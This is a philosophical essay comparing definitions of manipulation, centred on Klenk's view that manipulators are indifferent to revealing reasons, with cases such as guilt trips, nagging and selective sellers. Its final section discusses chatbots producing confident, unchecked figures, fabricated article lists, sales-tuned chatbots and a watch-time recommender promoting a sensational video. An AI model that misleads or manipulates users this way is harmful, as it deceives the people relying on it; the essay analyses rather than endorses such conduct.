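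So the account can imply that the politician manipulates voters. It is less clear that she does, because the case is complicated by what the voters don't know. Her arguments show them why the environment needs protection, but whether they should vote for *her* depends on whether she will protect it, and they don't know that she doesn't care. Perhaps their ignorance is what bothers us. Suppose instead that she will keep every promise because she wants a second term, and that she tells anyone who asks that she is in politics for the job. The voters then have sound arguments, a reliable candidate and no false beliefs about her, so it is hard to say how she manipulates them.

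Klenk could answer that the speaker acts manipulatively although nobody has been manipulated, because no injustice explains how the voters voted. This answer is consistent, but it means that her speech is manipulative because of what she would have said to other, more gullible people. Anyone who thinks of manipulation as something one person does to another will find this hard to accept, and will prefer to say that she has a manipulator's character but happens not to be manipulating anyone. Cova's scientist who hopes for a Nobel Prize raised the same kind of problem for Frankfurt.

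### Parents, cafeterias and discounts

The most common objection to a definition like this is that it counts nearly everyone as a manipulator. For example, a father who pretends the spoon is an aeroplane wants his daughter to eat her carrots but isn't trying to show her why she should. Klenk accepts that such parents are manipulating. He says the same of officials who use some kinds of nudge, a change in how they present a choice that steers people without removing any options. One of his examples is a school cafeteria manager who knows that children take more of the food in certain places and puts the healthy food there.

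Nudges aren't excused by the fact that some food has to go in prominent places, though their defenders often say so. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of a man on a packed subway train, where passengers can't help bumping into each other. He takes advantage of this to bump a rival for the same job out of the door just before it closes. The fact that somebody was going to get bumped doesn't excuse him. Klenk's account explains why the defence of nudges fails in the same way. A manager who puts the salad by the till only because the fridge is there isn't trying to influence anybody. But if the aim is to make children eat the salad, the manager is trying to influence them, and they can't learn from its position why they should eat it. Notices about what is in the food are different, at least if the manager puts them up to inform people.

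Klenk also concedes that his view invites us to see very many sales as manipulative, because sellers don't usually aim to show buyers their reasons. He replies that this isn't a criticism of the sellers, since manipulation is often permissible. In *Interpersonal Manipulation* he adds that manipulation is wrong when the setting calls for persuasion instead. For example, we expect parents to explain more as their children grow up, so the aeroplane game that is fine with a toddler would insult an eighteen-year-old.

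That is a good answer about parents, but it has two problems. First, we still have to explain what is wrong with the bad cases, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes about morally neutral definitions in general. Second, Klenk can no longer object that rival definitions are too broad. In *Ethics of generative AI and manipulation*, Klenk (2024) objects to counting everything between persuasion and coercion as manipulation, because this might include dressing up for a job interview. But a candidate wears a good suit because it makes a good impression, and would wear it even if it revealed nothing about his merits, so Klenk's own definition also counts him as manipulating the interviewer.

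Coercion is an even more awkward case for Klenk's account. In *(Online) Manipulation*, he allows that it may be a form of manipulation with something added, such as force. But in *Interpersonal Manipulation*, he says that coercers care a great deal about reasons, because a threat works only if it gives the victim a good reason to comply. The installer who disconnects the boiler in December wants the homeowner to see that she will be cold until she signs, but it is unclear whether he is thereby aiming to reveal a reason to her.

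If a reason counts even when the speaker has just created it, then the installer is trying to show her a reason, and so he isn't manipulating her. But one of Klenk's clearest cases of manipulation is Mark, a dreadful cook, who tells his wife Carola that he will hurt himself unless she eats the lunch he made. Mark has given Carola a reason to eat and wants her to see it, so the definition wouldn't count him as manipulating her either. Klenk could exclude reasons that the speaker has created. Mark and the installer would then count as manipulators, but so would a seller who openly takes £500 off the price, because a discount is a newly created reason to buy. Few people would call an honest discount manipulation. To sort these cases properly, Klenk needs a distinction between offers and threats, which his definition lacks.

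### Which reasons a method has to reveal

Klenk says that a method reveals reasons if it makes a person more likely to do what her reasons support, and to do it because she recognises those reasons. The method can be a picture, a hint or a display of emotion rather than an argument, so Klenk's ideal, like Wojtyła's norm, allows appeals to feeling.

Klenk doesn't say what a reason is. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy raises this question about theories on which manipulators interfere with people's ability to respond to reasons. It is unclear whether these are the reasons people actually have or the ones they think they have, and whether they are moral or merely prudential. The same questions apply to Klenk's account, and one of his own examples shows how much the answers matter.

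Klenk admits that he isn't sure whether the following case is manipulation. Kelly wants Bart to vote for Joe Biden, and there is plenty of evidence that Bart should, but Bart trusts only sources that favour Donald Trump. Bart also loves donkeys, the symbol of Biden's party, and believes that anyone associated with them belongs in office, so Kelly persuades him by appealing to the donkeys. Kelly has manipulated Bart if his reasons are the ones that the evidence supports, because Kelly has shown him none of those. But if his reasons are whatever he himself counts as a reason, Kelly has pointed one out to him.

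The narrow reading helps a little, because it makes the influencer's own view decisive. Kelly presumably doesn't think donkeys are a good reason to vote for anybody, so he can't be trying to reveal one. A different seller might sincerely believe that people's star signs determine which heating suits them, and go through the homeowner's birth chart with her. He reveals no reasons, but he is trying to, so on this reading he isn't manipulating her. That seems correct. He is like the lecturer who believed in his worthless system for beating casinos.

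However, this reading wrongly clears some people of manipulation because they hold convenient beliefs. A salesman might persuade himself that feeling good about a purchase is as good a reason as any to make it. Whenever he complimented a customer, he would then be trying to reveal a reason to her, so he could flatter customers without manipulating them. To count him as a manipulator, Klenk would have to say that some things are not reasons even if the speaker thinks they are, but he has so far left the details of the ideal open.

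### The honest advocate's mixed motives

Even an honest advocate picks the argument that works, which is why she opens with the bill. It is therefore unclear whether her choice is explained by the aim of revealing reasons or the aim of making a sale.

Klenk discusses mixed motives in a footnote. A manager who explains something to an employee may want to show him the reasons for it, but also to do her duty and finish work for the day. Klenk thinks it would be too demanding to require that the wish to reveal reasons be her only motive, or even her main one. He tentatively suggests that it must be at least one cause of her choice, and robust enough to lead to the same choice in a range of circumstances. Manipulators may have the wish too, but they give it up too easily when something else would work better.

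By this standard, the advocate isn't manipulating anyone. Klenk doesn't object to wanting to be effective, since everyone who tries to influence others wants that. The advocate may use whichever of her honest arguments works best, as long as she wouldn't swap it for a story about a poisoned family if that worked better. She considers only what gives people reasons and then chooses the most effective, whereas the politician will consider saying anything that wins votes.

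The suggestion is much less helpful about people who are only fairly honest. Most sellers would quite like their customers to understand what they are buying, so that wish can easily be one cause of a seller's choice. It is much less likely to persist in every circumstance. Plenty of decent salespeople would skip the sum at the end of a Friday if their own mortgage were overdue. How much temptation they must be able to resist is a matter of degree, but Klenk insists that an act either is manipulative or isn't, and that only its wrongness comes in degrees. It would be more natural to let manipulation itself come in degrees.

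Organisations make this harder, because the people in them can have different motives. Klenk discusses companies that tell the public how their algorithms work, for instance how a program calculates credit scores. A company that explains its program in a video is manipulating people if it chose a video to win their favour, but not if it chose one because people learn well from videos. But one employee may have wanted to help customers, another to satisfy a regulator and a third to improve the company's image. Klenk says that whose motives count is an open question. The video would be the same in any case, so customers couldn't tell from watching it whether the company was manipulating them.

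### Criticism since 2024

In 2024, Ulrik Franke published the most developed criticism from these years, about what might happen if people tried to put the account into practice. He relies on Isaiah Berlin's distinction between negative liberty, or freedom from outside constraints, and positive liberty, or living as your "higher self" would choose. Berlin thought positive liberty was valuable but dangerous, because people in power can claim to know what your higher self wants. Franke argues that this warning applies to an influencer who must help people make better decisions by revealing reasons to them, because such an influencer is promoting their positive liberty.

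Klenk replies that revealing reasons is largely a matter of giving people good information, which they need for negative liberty too. A lender who tells you that an algorithm's output determines your credit rating has given you accurate information, but it's useless if you don't know what a credit rating is. Klenk also replies that his ideal concerns how people come to believe or want things, not what they should believe or want, so it doesn't rely on the idea of a higher self. Finally, he points out that his account only defines manipulation, and that anyone who wants to restrict it has to give a further moral argument.

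The reply about process convincingly answers part of Franke's objection, since someone can show you the reasons for and against a heat pump without having a view on whether you should buy one. But Franke also worried that officials would have to interpret the ideal, and part of that worry remains. A regulator who wanted to stop companies from manipulating people in Klenk's sense would have to judge which messages the companies chose in order to reveal reasons. To do that, the regulator would have to decide what counts as a reason for the people who receive them, which Klenk has not yet specified.

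The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy (revised March 2026) likens Klenk's view to the idea that manipulation is a kind of trickery. It interprets Klenk's manipulator as negligent about whether he is tricking someone into changing her mind for a bad reason or for none. This fits the man who says "by a third", but not the politician, who knows that her voters are changing their minds for good reasons. If she isn't manipulating them, Klenk's account would be more plausible if it also required trickery or some other effect on the listener. If she is, then a manipulator need not make anyone think, feel or choose badly.

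## Rival definitions of manipulation and the cases that divide them

Klenk defines manipulation by how a speaker chooses a method of influence, so he can call a speaker manipulative without looking at what happened to the listener. Most other philosophers define it by what the speaker does to the listener, but they disagree about whether that means hiding something from her, tricking her, wearing her down or getting her to reason badly.

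Six cases bring out the disagreement.

- **The guilt trip.** Janice has booked a trip to New York, which her father Mike thinks is too dangerous. All weekend he keeps telling her how sick with fear her parents will be. He knows this will make her feel very guilty, and he thinks she ought to. She cancels.
- **Iago.** In Shakespeare's *Othello*, Iago poses as Othello's friend and convinces him that his wife Desdemona is unfaithful.
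- **Nagging.** A teenager asks for a new phone at every meal until his mother buys one.
- **The selective seller.** He tells a homeowner only true things about a heat pump, but leaves out that it will hum beneath her bedroom window.
- **The sincere racist.** He stirs up fear of another race because he believes the fear is justified.
- **The interview suit.** A candidate dresses well for a job interview.

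The guilt trip comes from the philosopher Anne Barnhill, in the version she published in 2014.

### Hidden influence

Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum (2019), in *Technology, autonomy, and manipulation*, define manipulation as hidden influence. On their account, a manipulator intentionally and covertly influences someone's decision by exploiting weaknesses in how that person decides. The influence is covert if the person isn't aware of it and couldn't easily become aware of it by asking what was affecting them.

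Their best argument is that people who discover that someone has manipulated them feel played, because they realise that they didn't understand their own motives at the time. People usually know when someone is threatening them or giving them reasons. They can also allow for an influence they know about. A shopper who notices that the expensive cereal is at eye level can choose another, or decide that she wants it anyway.

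Klenk rejects the definition of manipulation as hidden influence but admits that it solves a real problem by separating manipulation from coercion and from influence the target willingly accepts. If the target sees what the manipulator is doing and goes along willingly, it is hard to say what is wrong, and if she can't help complying even though she sees it, the manipulator seems to be coercing her.

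### Can people manipulate each other openly?

Klenk's main evidence against the hidden-influence view is a set of cases where nobody hides anything. Mike's guilt trip is one. In another, taken from Moti Gorin, Adams is competing for a promotion with Wilson, a recovering alcoholic. Adams drinks in front of Wilson, offers him drinks and praises drunkenness, without hiding his aim, until Wilson relapses. Klenk also imagines Zaire, an expert in online advertising who doesn't plan to have children. As she nears thirty, she sees more and more advertisements for baby products. She knows why she is seeing them and tries to ignore them, but begins to have doubts anyway. Allen Wood, whom Klenk quotes, finds it "more appalling than reassuring" that advertisers can manipulate people without deceiving them.

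Klenk also has a more theoretical argument against the view that manipulation must stay hidden. On this view, an attempt that the target sees through isn't manipulation. Suppose a car salesman tells a buyer to imagine his colleagues' faces when they see him in the more expensive model. Whether the salesman manipulated him would depend on whether the buyer was alert enough to recognise the trick. Klenk thinks what makes an act manipulative should be something the manipulator does. He adds that this view makes victims partly responsible for preventing their own manipulation, and encourages governments to educate the public when they should be restraining the manipulators.

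The obvious reply is that trying to hide the influence is enough, so the salesman acted manipulatively even though he failed. Klenk is only half right that his opponents reject this reply. Susser and colleagues write that "attempted covertness" is central to manipulation, and add that a manipulator has *succeeded* only if the target is unaware. This distinction is reasonable, and much like Klenk's own between acting manipulatively and manipulating someone. Similarly, a liar whom nobody believes hasn't deceived anyone, but this doesn't make gullible people responsible for being deceived. So the theoretical argument is weaker than it looks.

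The cases are harder to answer, because in several of them nobody tries to hide what they are doing. Susser and colleagues suspect that people who guilt or tempt others openly have usually tried to do it covertly and failed. They may be right, but a definition has to hold for the unusual cases too. Barnhill's *You're Too Smart to Be Manipulated By This Paper* discusses an example by Joel Rudinow in which a man called Jones is leaving for his weekly poker game when his wife starts to seduce him. He accuses her of doing it only to keep him at home, and she admits it at once. Both know what she is doing, and the seduction may still work.

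Some philosophers say instead that a manipulator must hide his *intentions*. Radim Bělohrad holds that manipulators always project intentions other than their real ones, and Gregory Whitfield holds that they keep their intentions deniable. These accounts fit Iago very well. But as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out, a teenager who manipulates by nagging for a phone obviously wants a phone. Barnhill seems right that manipulators prefer to work covertly, because people resist less when they don't notice, but that some don't need to.

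### Trickery, and whose standards count

Robert Noggle gave the best-known version of the trickery view in 1996. He compared beliefs, desires and emotions to levers, each with an ideal setting. Beliefs should be true and relevant, desires should fit what a person thinks she has reason to do, and emotions should draw her attention to what matters most. To act manipulatively is to try to move someone's levers away from these settings.

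Noggle's account allows for honest appeals to feeling. In a passage Barnhill quotes, Noggle imagines someone describing starving children in Rwanda in vivid detail, so that a friend will feel as sad as their suffering warrants. Noggle calls this "non-rational counselling" and doesn't count it as manipulation.

People often disagree about how sad or angry they should be, so Noggle had to say whose ideals count. According to Werner's (2024) reconstruction in *Influencer-Centered Accounts of Manipulation*, Noggle doubted that there is an objective standard for emotions. If the target's own ideals counted, people who didn't know those ideals could never tell whether they were manipulating her. So he chose the ideals of the person doing the influencing. This makes manipulation like lying, which depends on whether the speaker himself thinks his statement is false.

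The two versions of Barnhill's guilt trip show how this choice can affect whether an act counts as manipulation. In her early draft, Janice is going to Brazil, and Mike's real objection is that she should save her money. He talks about danger to make her feel guiltier than he thinks she should, so by Noggle's standard he manipulates her. In the published version, he thinks her guilt is appropriate, so by the same standard he doesn't manipulate her, even though he says much the same thing.

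Noggle accepted this kind of result, saying that a racist who sincerely thinks racial fear is appropriate doesn't act manipulatively when he incites it, and neither does a child who sulks because he believes he deserves more attention. Werner makes it harder to accept. He imagines a racist school principal who talks down to a student from an oppressed group in a tone meant to frighten her and stop her thinking clearly. The principal sincerely believes that she should be fearful and submissive. Werner also imagines Egon, who believes that other people's minds are in their ideal state when they serve Egon's interests. By Noggle's 1996 definition, the principal isn't manipulating his student, and Egon can lie and play on people's emotions for his own benefit without manipulating anybody.

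An objective standard would count the racist, the principal and Egon as manipulators. But on its own, it would also count the honest advocate who has misread an electricity tariff, because she gives the homeowner a false belief. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia, Barnhill thinks our use of the word "manipulation" is inconsistent on this point.

Claudia Mills defines manipulation more narrowly, as knowingly offering bad reasons disguised as good ones. Barnhill objects that some manipulators offer no reasons, such as a homeowner who bakes cookies before a viewing so that buyers will like the smell of the house.

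Barnhill's own definition adds to Noggle's the condition that the target must fall short of the ideals in ways that are typically, or in this case probably, against the target's self-interest. She supports this with fictional examples about George W. Bush. In one, Dick Cheney gets Bush to approve torture and invade Iraq by flattering his image of himself as a tough man. In another, Karl Rove gets the same decisions by telling Bush that they will help him win re-election. Bush decides badly both times, but Barnhill thinks only Cheney manipulates him, because Rove appeals to his self-interest. The contrast is convincing, but explaining it may not require a condition about self-interest. Winning re-election is a reason for Bush to act, even if a shameful one, and Rove points it out to him, while Cheney offers him only a flattering picture of himself.

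### Pressure, and the mistake account

The view that manipulation is trickery doesn't easily explain nagging. A mother whose teenager nags her into buying a phone needn't have any false beliefs or misplaced emotions. Ruth Faden, Tom Beauchamp and Nancy King described a similar case in medicine, where a doctor makes it clear that he will be upset if his patient refuses a drug. The patient isn't convinced, but he takes it because refusing would be awkward. On a rival view, manipulation can be pressure too weak to count as coercion. The Stanford Encyclopedia notes that most philosophers who write about such pressure treat it as one kind of manipulation and accept that there are others.

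One could therefore define manipulation as trickery or pressure. Rudinow's 1978 definition does this, covering both deceiving people and playing on their supposed weaknesses. But this leaves it unclear why we use one word for two such different things. Cardiff University adds a practical objection to definitions that list several features. A company trying to avoid all of them may find that avoiding one makes it harder to avoid another, for instance if being open with users about one thing makes it harder to protect them from something else.

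Noggle's book *Manipulation* (2025) covers gaslighting, flattery, nagging and emotional blackmail, among other tactics, and he now thinks they all work by getting someone to make a mistake (the mistake account). Someone who falls for a trick adopts a faulty belief, desire or emotion, while someone who gives in to manipulative pressure acts *akratically*, meaning against their own better judgement. If the mother thinks the phone is a bad idea and buys it anyway because she can't face another dinner, she has made a mistake, though nobody has deceived her.

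The mistake account also helps answer one of Klenk's objections to the trickery view. In Klenk's example, a politician makes sexist remarks to provoke his opponents, and their angry protests win him votes from his own supporters and from undecided voters. Their anger is appropriate, so he hasn't tricked them into a faulty emotion. But they may have made a tactical mistake by protesting in a way that helped him.

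Nagging is a harder case for the mistake account. Suppose the mother decides that quiet meals until Christmas are worth the £200 the phone costs, and buys it without regret. She hasn't acted against her better judgement, so on this account her son hasn't manipulated her, although he nagged her exactly as before. Noggle could say that the boy has merely offered a trade and she has accepted it. That reply has some plausibility, but most parents would probably still call him manipulative. The Stanford Encyclopedia leaves it open whether Noggle's claim about pressure will convince people.

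### Interfering with someone's reasons

Massimo Renzo's definition is close to both Noggle's and Klenk's. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia, he thinks manipulators intentionally interfere with people's efforts to respond to their reasons, to make them fall short. The target may fail to do what she has reason to do, or do it for the wrong reason.

The part about wrong reasons explains how someone can manipulate a person into doing something sensible. Barnhill describes a stubborn patient who won't take his heart medicine until a nurse says flirtatiously, "You're not going to make me beg, are you?" He has an excellent reason to take it, but he takes it to please her.

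Renzo's view that manipulators exploit people's ability to reason also improves on the older idea that they bypass it. Subliminal advertising might bypass reasoning if it worked as well as people imagine, but hardly any everyday manipulation does. Othello, for example, thinks hard about Desdemona but reaches the wrong conclusion because Iago controls the information he has.

Renzo's definition, however, requires the manipulator to want the target to fall short, and Klenk's doesn't. The seller who says "by a third" because it closes sales wants the homeowner to sign, whether or not she reasons well. If Renzo's "in order to" means what it seems to mean, his definition doesn't count this as manipulation.

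### Treating someone as a mechanism

After so many counterexamples, some philosophers have given up on a definition. Felicia Ackerman suggested in 1995 that many features are related to manipulation, including deviousness, pressure and ulterior motives, but that none is necessary or sufficient. Barnhill found this view tempting, and joked that she would fall back on it when readers raised their seventeen counterexamples to her own definition.

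Cohen (2025), in *Manipulation*, treats manipulation as a cluster concept, meaning that a set of criteria governs the word but no single criterion has to apply. The Stanford Encyclopedia lists his criteria: the manipulator intends to operate the target like a machine, gets into her head, exploits her psychological vulnerabilities, isn't transparent, affects her in ways she doesn't want, and departs from what people would expect in the situation. The more of these apply, and the more strongly, the closer an act is to a clear case of manipulation. Unlike Klenk, Cohen thinks there is no sharp line between manipulation and other kinds of influence.

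This explains why people argue about borderline cases without either side being confused. It also fits the interview suit, which everybody expects and which exploits very little. But Cohen thinks one idea, which he calls "mechanification", holds the cluster together. In *Manipulation and Respect for Persons* (2025), another chapter of his book, he says the essence of manipulation is treating people as if they were machines. If every manipulator has to do that, Cohen has a necessary condition after all. He could answer that mechanification is a metaphor, which can fit an act more or less well, and so can't serve as a test. But nearly all the rival views can use the same metaphor. Noggle writes of levers, and Mills also compares reasons in a manipulator's hands to levers. Since the metaphor expresses what these views agree about, we can't use it to decide which of them is right.

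In *Manipulation*, an editorial for the Journal of Practical Ethics, De Marco and Davies announced a debate between Noggle and Cohen for September 2026 and comments by four other authors for March 2027.

### How the definitions divide the cases

The table applies each definition to the six cases. Noggle and Klenk have given some of the answers themselves, and the others follow from the definitions. Here the pressure view is a claim about only one kind of manipulation, so a person whose case is marked "no pressure" may still be manipulating in some other way.

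| | Guilt trip | Iago | Nagging | Selective seller | Sincere racist | Interview suit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden influence | No | Yes | No | Yes | No, if he is open about it | Only if it is meant to work unnoticed |
| Trickery (Noggle, 1996) | No, since Mike thinks the guilt is appropriate | Yes | Only if meant to weaken her will | Yes | No | Only if he thinks the impression is false |
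| Mistake account | If her guilt is excessive, or she acts against her better judgement | Yes | If she acts against her better judgement | Yes | Depends on whose standards decide what is a mistake | Only if it misleads the interviewer |
| Interference with reasons (Renzo) | No, if Mike wants her to respond to a real reason | Yes | Only if meant to weaken her will | Yes | No | Only if meant to mislead |
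| Pressure | Yes | No pressure | Yes | No pressure | No pressure | No pressure |
| Cluster concept | To some degree | Clearly | To some degree | To some degree | To some degree | Hardly |
| Indifference view | Yes, according to Klenk | Yes | Yes | Yes | No, if he is trying to show people a danger | Yes |

Apart from the pressure view, which isn't about such cases, the definitions agree about Iago and mostly agree about the selective seller. They disagree about manipulators who are open, like Mike and the teenager, or sincere, like Mike and the racist. Only the indifference view clearly counts both the nagging teenager and the well-dressed candidate as manipulators, which supports the view in the teenager's case but is a problem for it in the candidate's.

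### Is indifference necessary?

Iago seems an obvious counterexample to the claim that manipulators are indifferent to truth. He is very careful about what Othello believes, and he has to keep track of the facts because one honest conversation between Othello and Desdemona could ruin his plan.

Iago cares about the facts only as far as they affect his plan. If Desdemona had been unfaithful, he would presumably have told Othello so with pleasure, and for the same reason. By the test Stokke and Fallis propose for bullshitters, he isn't guided by the truth. The selective seller, who checks every sentence, is a better counterexample because he manipulates people without being indifferent to truth, as does the politician who dodges the question about *Roe v. Wade*.

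Indifference to reasons is a more plausible mark of manipulation than indifference to truth. Klenk's later wording covers Iago and the selective seller as well as the liar. But Iago and a bored salesman are alike only in that neither is trying to show anybody a reason. That similarity is modest, though it may be enough for a necessary condition of manipulation.

A real counterexample to Klenk's definition would be a manipulator who *is* trying to show his target a reason, and Mike might be one. Janice's parents' fear is arguably a reason for her to stay at home, and Mike is telling her about it. Klenk lists the guilt trip among the cases his definition gets right, but he doesn't explain why.

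The answer may lie in the repetition, since Mike tells Janice all weekend that her parents will be frightened. She learns this the first time he says it. If he is still saying it on Sunday, a day and a half later, he is probably no longer trying to inform her. On Klenk's view he is then manipulating her, even though he believes every word. If he thinks she hasn't understood how frightened they are, he is just an anxious father who goes on too long. This seems a more sensible way to distinguish the two cases than asking only whether he thinks her guilt is appropriate.

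The sincere racist is similar. If he is trying to show people a danger he believes in, he isn't manipulating them in Klenk's sense, though he may be doing them and others great harm. He is manipulating them if he would tell any story that frightened them, whether or not it showed them the danger. Klenk's definition also handles the school principal better than Noggle's does, because a principal who uses a tone of voice to stop a student thinking isn't trying to show her a reason. Egon isn't a counterexample either, because believing that other people exist to serve him isn't the same as trying to show them why they should. So none of these cases refutes the claim that indifference to reasons, in Klenk's thin sense, is necessary for manipulation.

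### Is it sufficient?

Harmless cases don't by themselves refute the claim that indifference is sufficient for manipulation, since Klenk thinks manipulation is often permissible. A counterexample has to be indifferent influence that people wouldn't call manipulation.

The interview suit is a good candidate, and Barnhill gives another. She compares a homeowner who bakes cookies before a viewing with a baker who puts fresh cookies in an open window so that the smell will bring people in. She thinks the homeowner is manipulating people and the baker isn't, because a nice smell is a poor reason to buy a house but a good reason to buy a cookie. On Klenk's account, the answer depends on the baker's motives. He isn't manipulating passers-by if he wants them to know that the cookies are fresh, but he is if he would happily have used an artificial scent, even though the cookies, the smell and the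 customers are the same in both cases. It would be more natural to say that the baker with the second motive is willing to manipulate people but hasn't needed to.

Barnhill also imagines Mike secretly giving Janice the drug ecstasy so that she will agree to cancel her trip. Mike isn't trying to show her any reasons, but Barnhill thinks that drugging someone isn't manipulation, because manipulators work more directly on what people believe, want and feel. Although she admits that "directly" is imprecise, the case suggests that Klenk's definition is too broad.

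Drawing on the rival views, we could say that people act manipulatively if they aren't trying to reveal reasons and their method works, if it works at all, by getting someone to make a mistake. The second condition comes from Noggle, with Renzo's wrong reasons counted among the mistakes. The Stanford Encyclopedia hints at such a hybrid when it compares Klenk's view with the trickery view. The hybrid excludes the baker, whose customers make no mistake, and the candidate whose interviewer expects a suit and makes allowances for it. It still includes the homeowner with her cookies, Iago and the selective seller. Drugging would need a separate exclusion, and the mother who calmly decides that the phone is worth the money would remain a problem.

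The condition about mistakes can't replace the condition about indifference, as the seller who says "by a third" shows. Mills requires a manipulator to know that his reasons are bad, and Renzo requires him to want the target to fall short. The seller has never checked his figure, so he doesn't know whether it is wrong, and he wants only a signature. He can manipulate the homeowner only if it is possible to manipulate someone without having any view about whether you are misleading them.

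Even if the pump does cut her bill by a third, she was still mistaken in believing that he had looked into it.

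## Whether a machine can be indifferent to truth

When a homeowner asks a chatbot about her heating bill, it may also answer "by a third", and she may assume that something calculated the figure. Indifference sounds like a state of mind, and many philosophers doubt that a language model, the kind of program behind a chatbot, has any. It is therefore unclear whether the chatbot is indifferent to truth, as the seller is, even if nothing calculated the figure.

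### The charge against ChatGPT

The current debate began with "ChatGPT is bullshit", a 2024 article by the Glasgow philosophers Michael Townsen Hicks, James Humphries and Joe Slater. They object to calling a chatbot's false statements "hallucinations", because the word suggests that the program is trying to perceive the world and occasionally gets it wrong. A language model estimates which words are likely to follow the words so far. Many of its sentences are true because much of what people write is true. But according to the article, developers design these programs to sound like people, with accuracy as a by-product.

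The article divides bullshit into two kinds, hard and soft. Wyatt explains in *Output first*, a talk reviewing the debate, that both involve indifference to truth. Only hard bullshit also involves an intention to mislead the audience about what the speaker is trying to do. By these definitions, the indifferent seller is a hard bullshitter and Fania Pascal is a soft one.

Hicks, Humphries and Slater argue that ChatGPT is at least a soft bullshitter, because it doesn't intend to tell the truth. Either it has no intentions, or it intends to produce convincing text. They are more tentative about hard bullshit. If ChatGPT's function of imitating a human speaker counts as an intention, they think it may be trying to pass for something it isn't.

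The first half of this argument is too broad, since a rock doesn't intend to tell the truth either. The article's reply is that rocks don't produce sentences that look like statements. That is fair, but it means that the program's indifference is no more remarkable than the rock's, and that only the sentences distinguish the two cases. The second half depends on how developers train a particular system. It fits a model that they have trained only to continue text, but it fits much less well if they have then rewarded the model for correct answers.

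### Can something without beliefs disregard the truth?

The most direct objection is that Frankfurt was describing people, who have beliefs and can choose to ignore the truth. ChatGPT has no beliefs and cannot make that choice, according to *When the Wrong AI Gets Called "Bullshit"*, a blog post about a paper in the journal *AI and Ethics*. The paper calls the charge against ChatGPT a category error, since on this view a chatbot cannot disregard the truth.

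The post's author nevertheless gave the same prompts to ChatGPT and to DeepSeek, a Chinese model, to see which behaved more *like* a bullshitter. One prompt asked what happened to Gaul if Rome conquered Julius Caesar. ChatGPT tended to point out that Caesar was a Roman, while DeepSeek tended to carry on with a fluent account of Gaul's later history. The author published no scores, so this is little evidence of which model was better. Still, the author, who denies that either model has beliefs, found a difference between them that looks very much like a difference in concern for truth.

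A related objection is that a program without intentions doesn't *say* anything, so it can't say anything indifferently. One reply is to judge indifference by the system's procedure instead of its attitude. On this view, a system is indifferent to truth if no part of it checks the content of an answer before the user receives it. A chatbot that looks up today's electricity tariff before answering would then not be bullshitting, even if the tariff page were out of date. An advantage of this test is that engineers could fix a system that fails it. But a system that checks its answers can still manipulate people, as can an advertiser who verifies every sentence for his lawyers.

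Other writers are more willing to attribute beliefs to machines. Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Machine Bullshit*, treat AI systems as agents that can bullshit in Frankfurt's full sense. They define a system's "effective intent" by the outcomes it prioritises and its "effective belief" by how it represents reality internally. *The Polite Liar* (2025) instead describes "bullshit without bullshitter", which requires no agent. On its account, any process that generates assertions has the functional profile of bullshit if it is rewarded for seeming convincing regardless of accuracy.

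*Do large language models have a legal duty to tell the truth?* quotes Frankfurt on both mindless repetition and manipulation, which are easy to confuse in the case of language models. A model that only continues text resembles the mindless repeater, and its errors needn't push anybody in a particular direction. If developers then train it with rewards for getting some response from people, it starts to resemble the seller.

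### Judging the output instead

Gunkel and Coghlan proposed in 2025 that we judge a model's output rather than the process that produces it. Wyatt sets out their reasons. Models tuned for correctness seem to track the truth but still sometimes produce bullshit, and an account based on complete indifference can't explain both. Comparing a model with a careless human also implies that the model is capable of concern, which it may not be. Finally, Hicks, Humphries and Slater's account counts everything a model writes as bullshit. Wyatt illustrates this problem with a list of five articles from ChatGPT, none of which existed, and a report from Claude that found real flaws in a draft paper. Most people would call only the list bullshit.

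Wyatt's own definition simplifies Cova's. An assertion that someone or something offers as a contribution to an inquiry is bullshit if it doesn't further any of the inquiry's aims. A system is bullshitting if it is running a process that produces bullshit more often than not.

This is useful to a reader deciding whether to rely on a piece of text, but it doesn't help identify manipulation. The honest advocate who has misread a tariff gives the homeowner a figure that may serve none of her aims, in which case the figure would be bullshit. Suppose a chatbot tells the homeowner something true and relevant, but would have told her something false if that closed more sales. Its answer furthers her inquiry, so it isn't bullshit. If the chatbot is doing anything wrong, the fault is in why it gave that answer.

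### Asking what explains the output

Klenk's account lets us ask why a system produced an output without asking what anybody had in mind, because his later wording can be read in terms of function. We ask what effect the output is there to produce, and whether the aim of revealing reasons helps explain why the system produced this output rather than another.

Klenk gives two arguments for leaving intentions out of the definition of manipulation. First, accounts based on trickery require someone who means to trick, but an automated system may come to influence people in ways that nobody meant. Second, future systems may build a profile of each person and write the persuasive message with no human choosing the words. Klenk cites Pepp and co-authors in support, who in 2022 discussed a definition that doesn't require intention.

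The next difficulty is what "function" means. Routledge (2025), in *Has the world gone botshit crazy?*, argues that earlier replies to Hicks, Humphries and Slater failed to answer them fully on their own terms, and turns to philosophical theories of function to do so. One, from Larry Wright in 1973, holds roughly that a thing's function is whichever of its effects explains why it is there. Another, by Wybo Houkes and Pieter Vermaas, ties an artefact's function to its designers' plan for its use. The two theories can give the same program different functions. Suppose a company designs a chatbot to inform its customers, but each month keeps whichever version sells the most. The chatbot's function is to inform according to the designers' plan, but to sell on Wright's theory, because its sales explain why this version is still running.

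The explanation in Wright's sense seems more relevant to manipulation, because a plan that no longer affects what the program produces can't protect the customer.

### A recommender tuned for watch time

Klenk's example is the "watch next" suggestion on a video site. Suppose a homeowner has just watched a review of heat pumps. The site's recommender, the program that picks what to offer next, scores each video by how many minutes she is likely to watch. An engineer's guide to heat loss scores three and a video called "The Heat Pump Scandal" scores nineteen, so the recommender puts "The Heat Pump Scandal" at the top of her screen.

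The recommender hasn't asserted anything, so it hasn't produced bullshit. But the suggestion is meant to keep her watching, and she got this video because of the predicted nineteen minutes. She would have got it whether it was accurate or full of errors. On Klenk's view, the suggestion is manipulative because its function is not to reveal reasons.

People watch some videos they later wish they hadn't, and a recommender tuned for watch time treats these the same as videos they would choose on reflection. The site could reply that people watch what interests them, and that interest is a good reason to watch a video. This is partly right. If watch time always matched what viewers would choose on reflection, a recommender tuned for it would behave exactly like one tuned to help them. It would then be in the position of Gorin's politician, whose voters respond only to good arguments.

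Klenk suggests testing such cases by comparing what the system offered with what it would have offered if its aim had been to reveal reasons to this user. Here the engineer's guide would presumably have come first, and the discrepancy is a sign of indifference. It isn't proof, because a recommender designed to inform her could also make a poor choice. Someone also has to decide what the helpful choice would have been, which is hard for heat pumps and much harder for politics.

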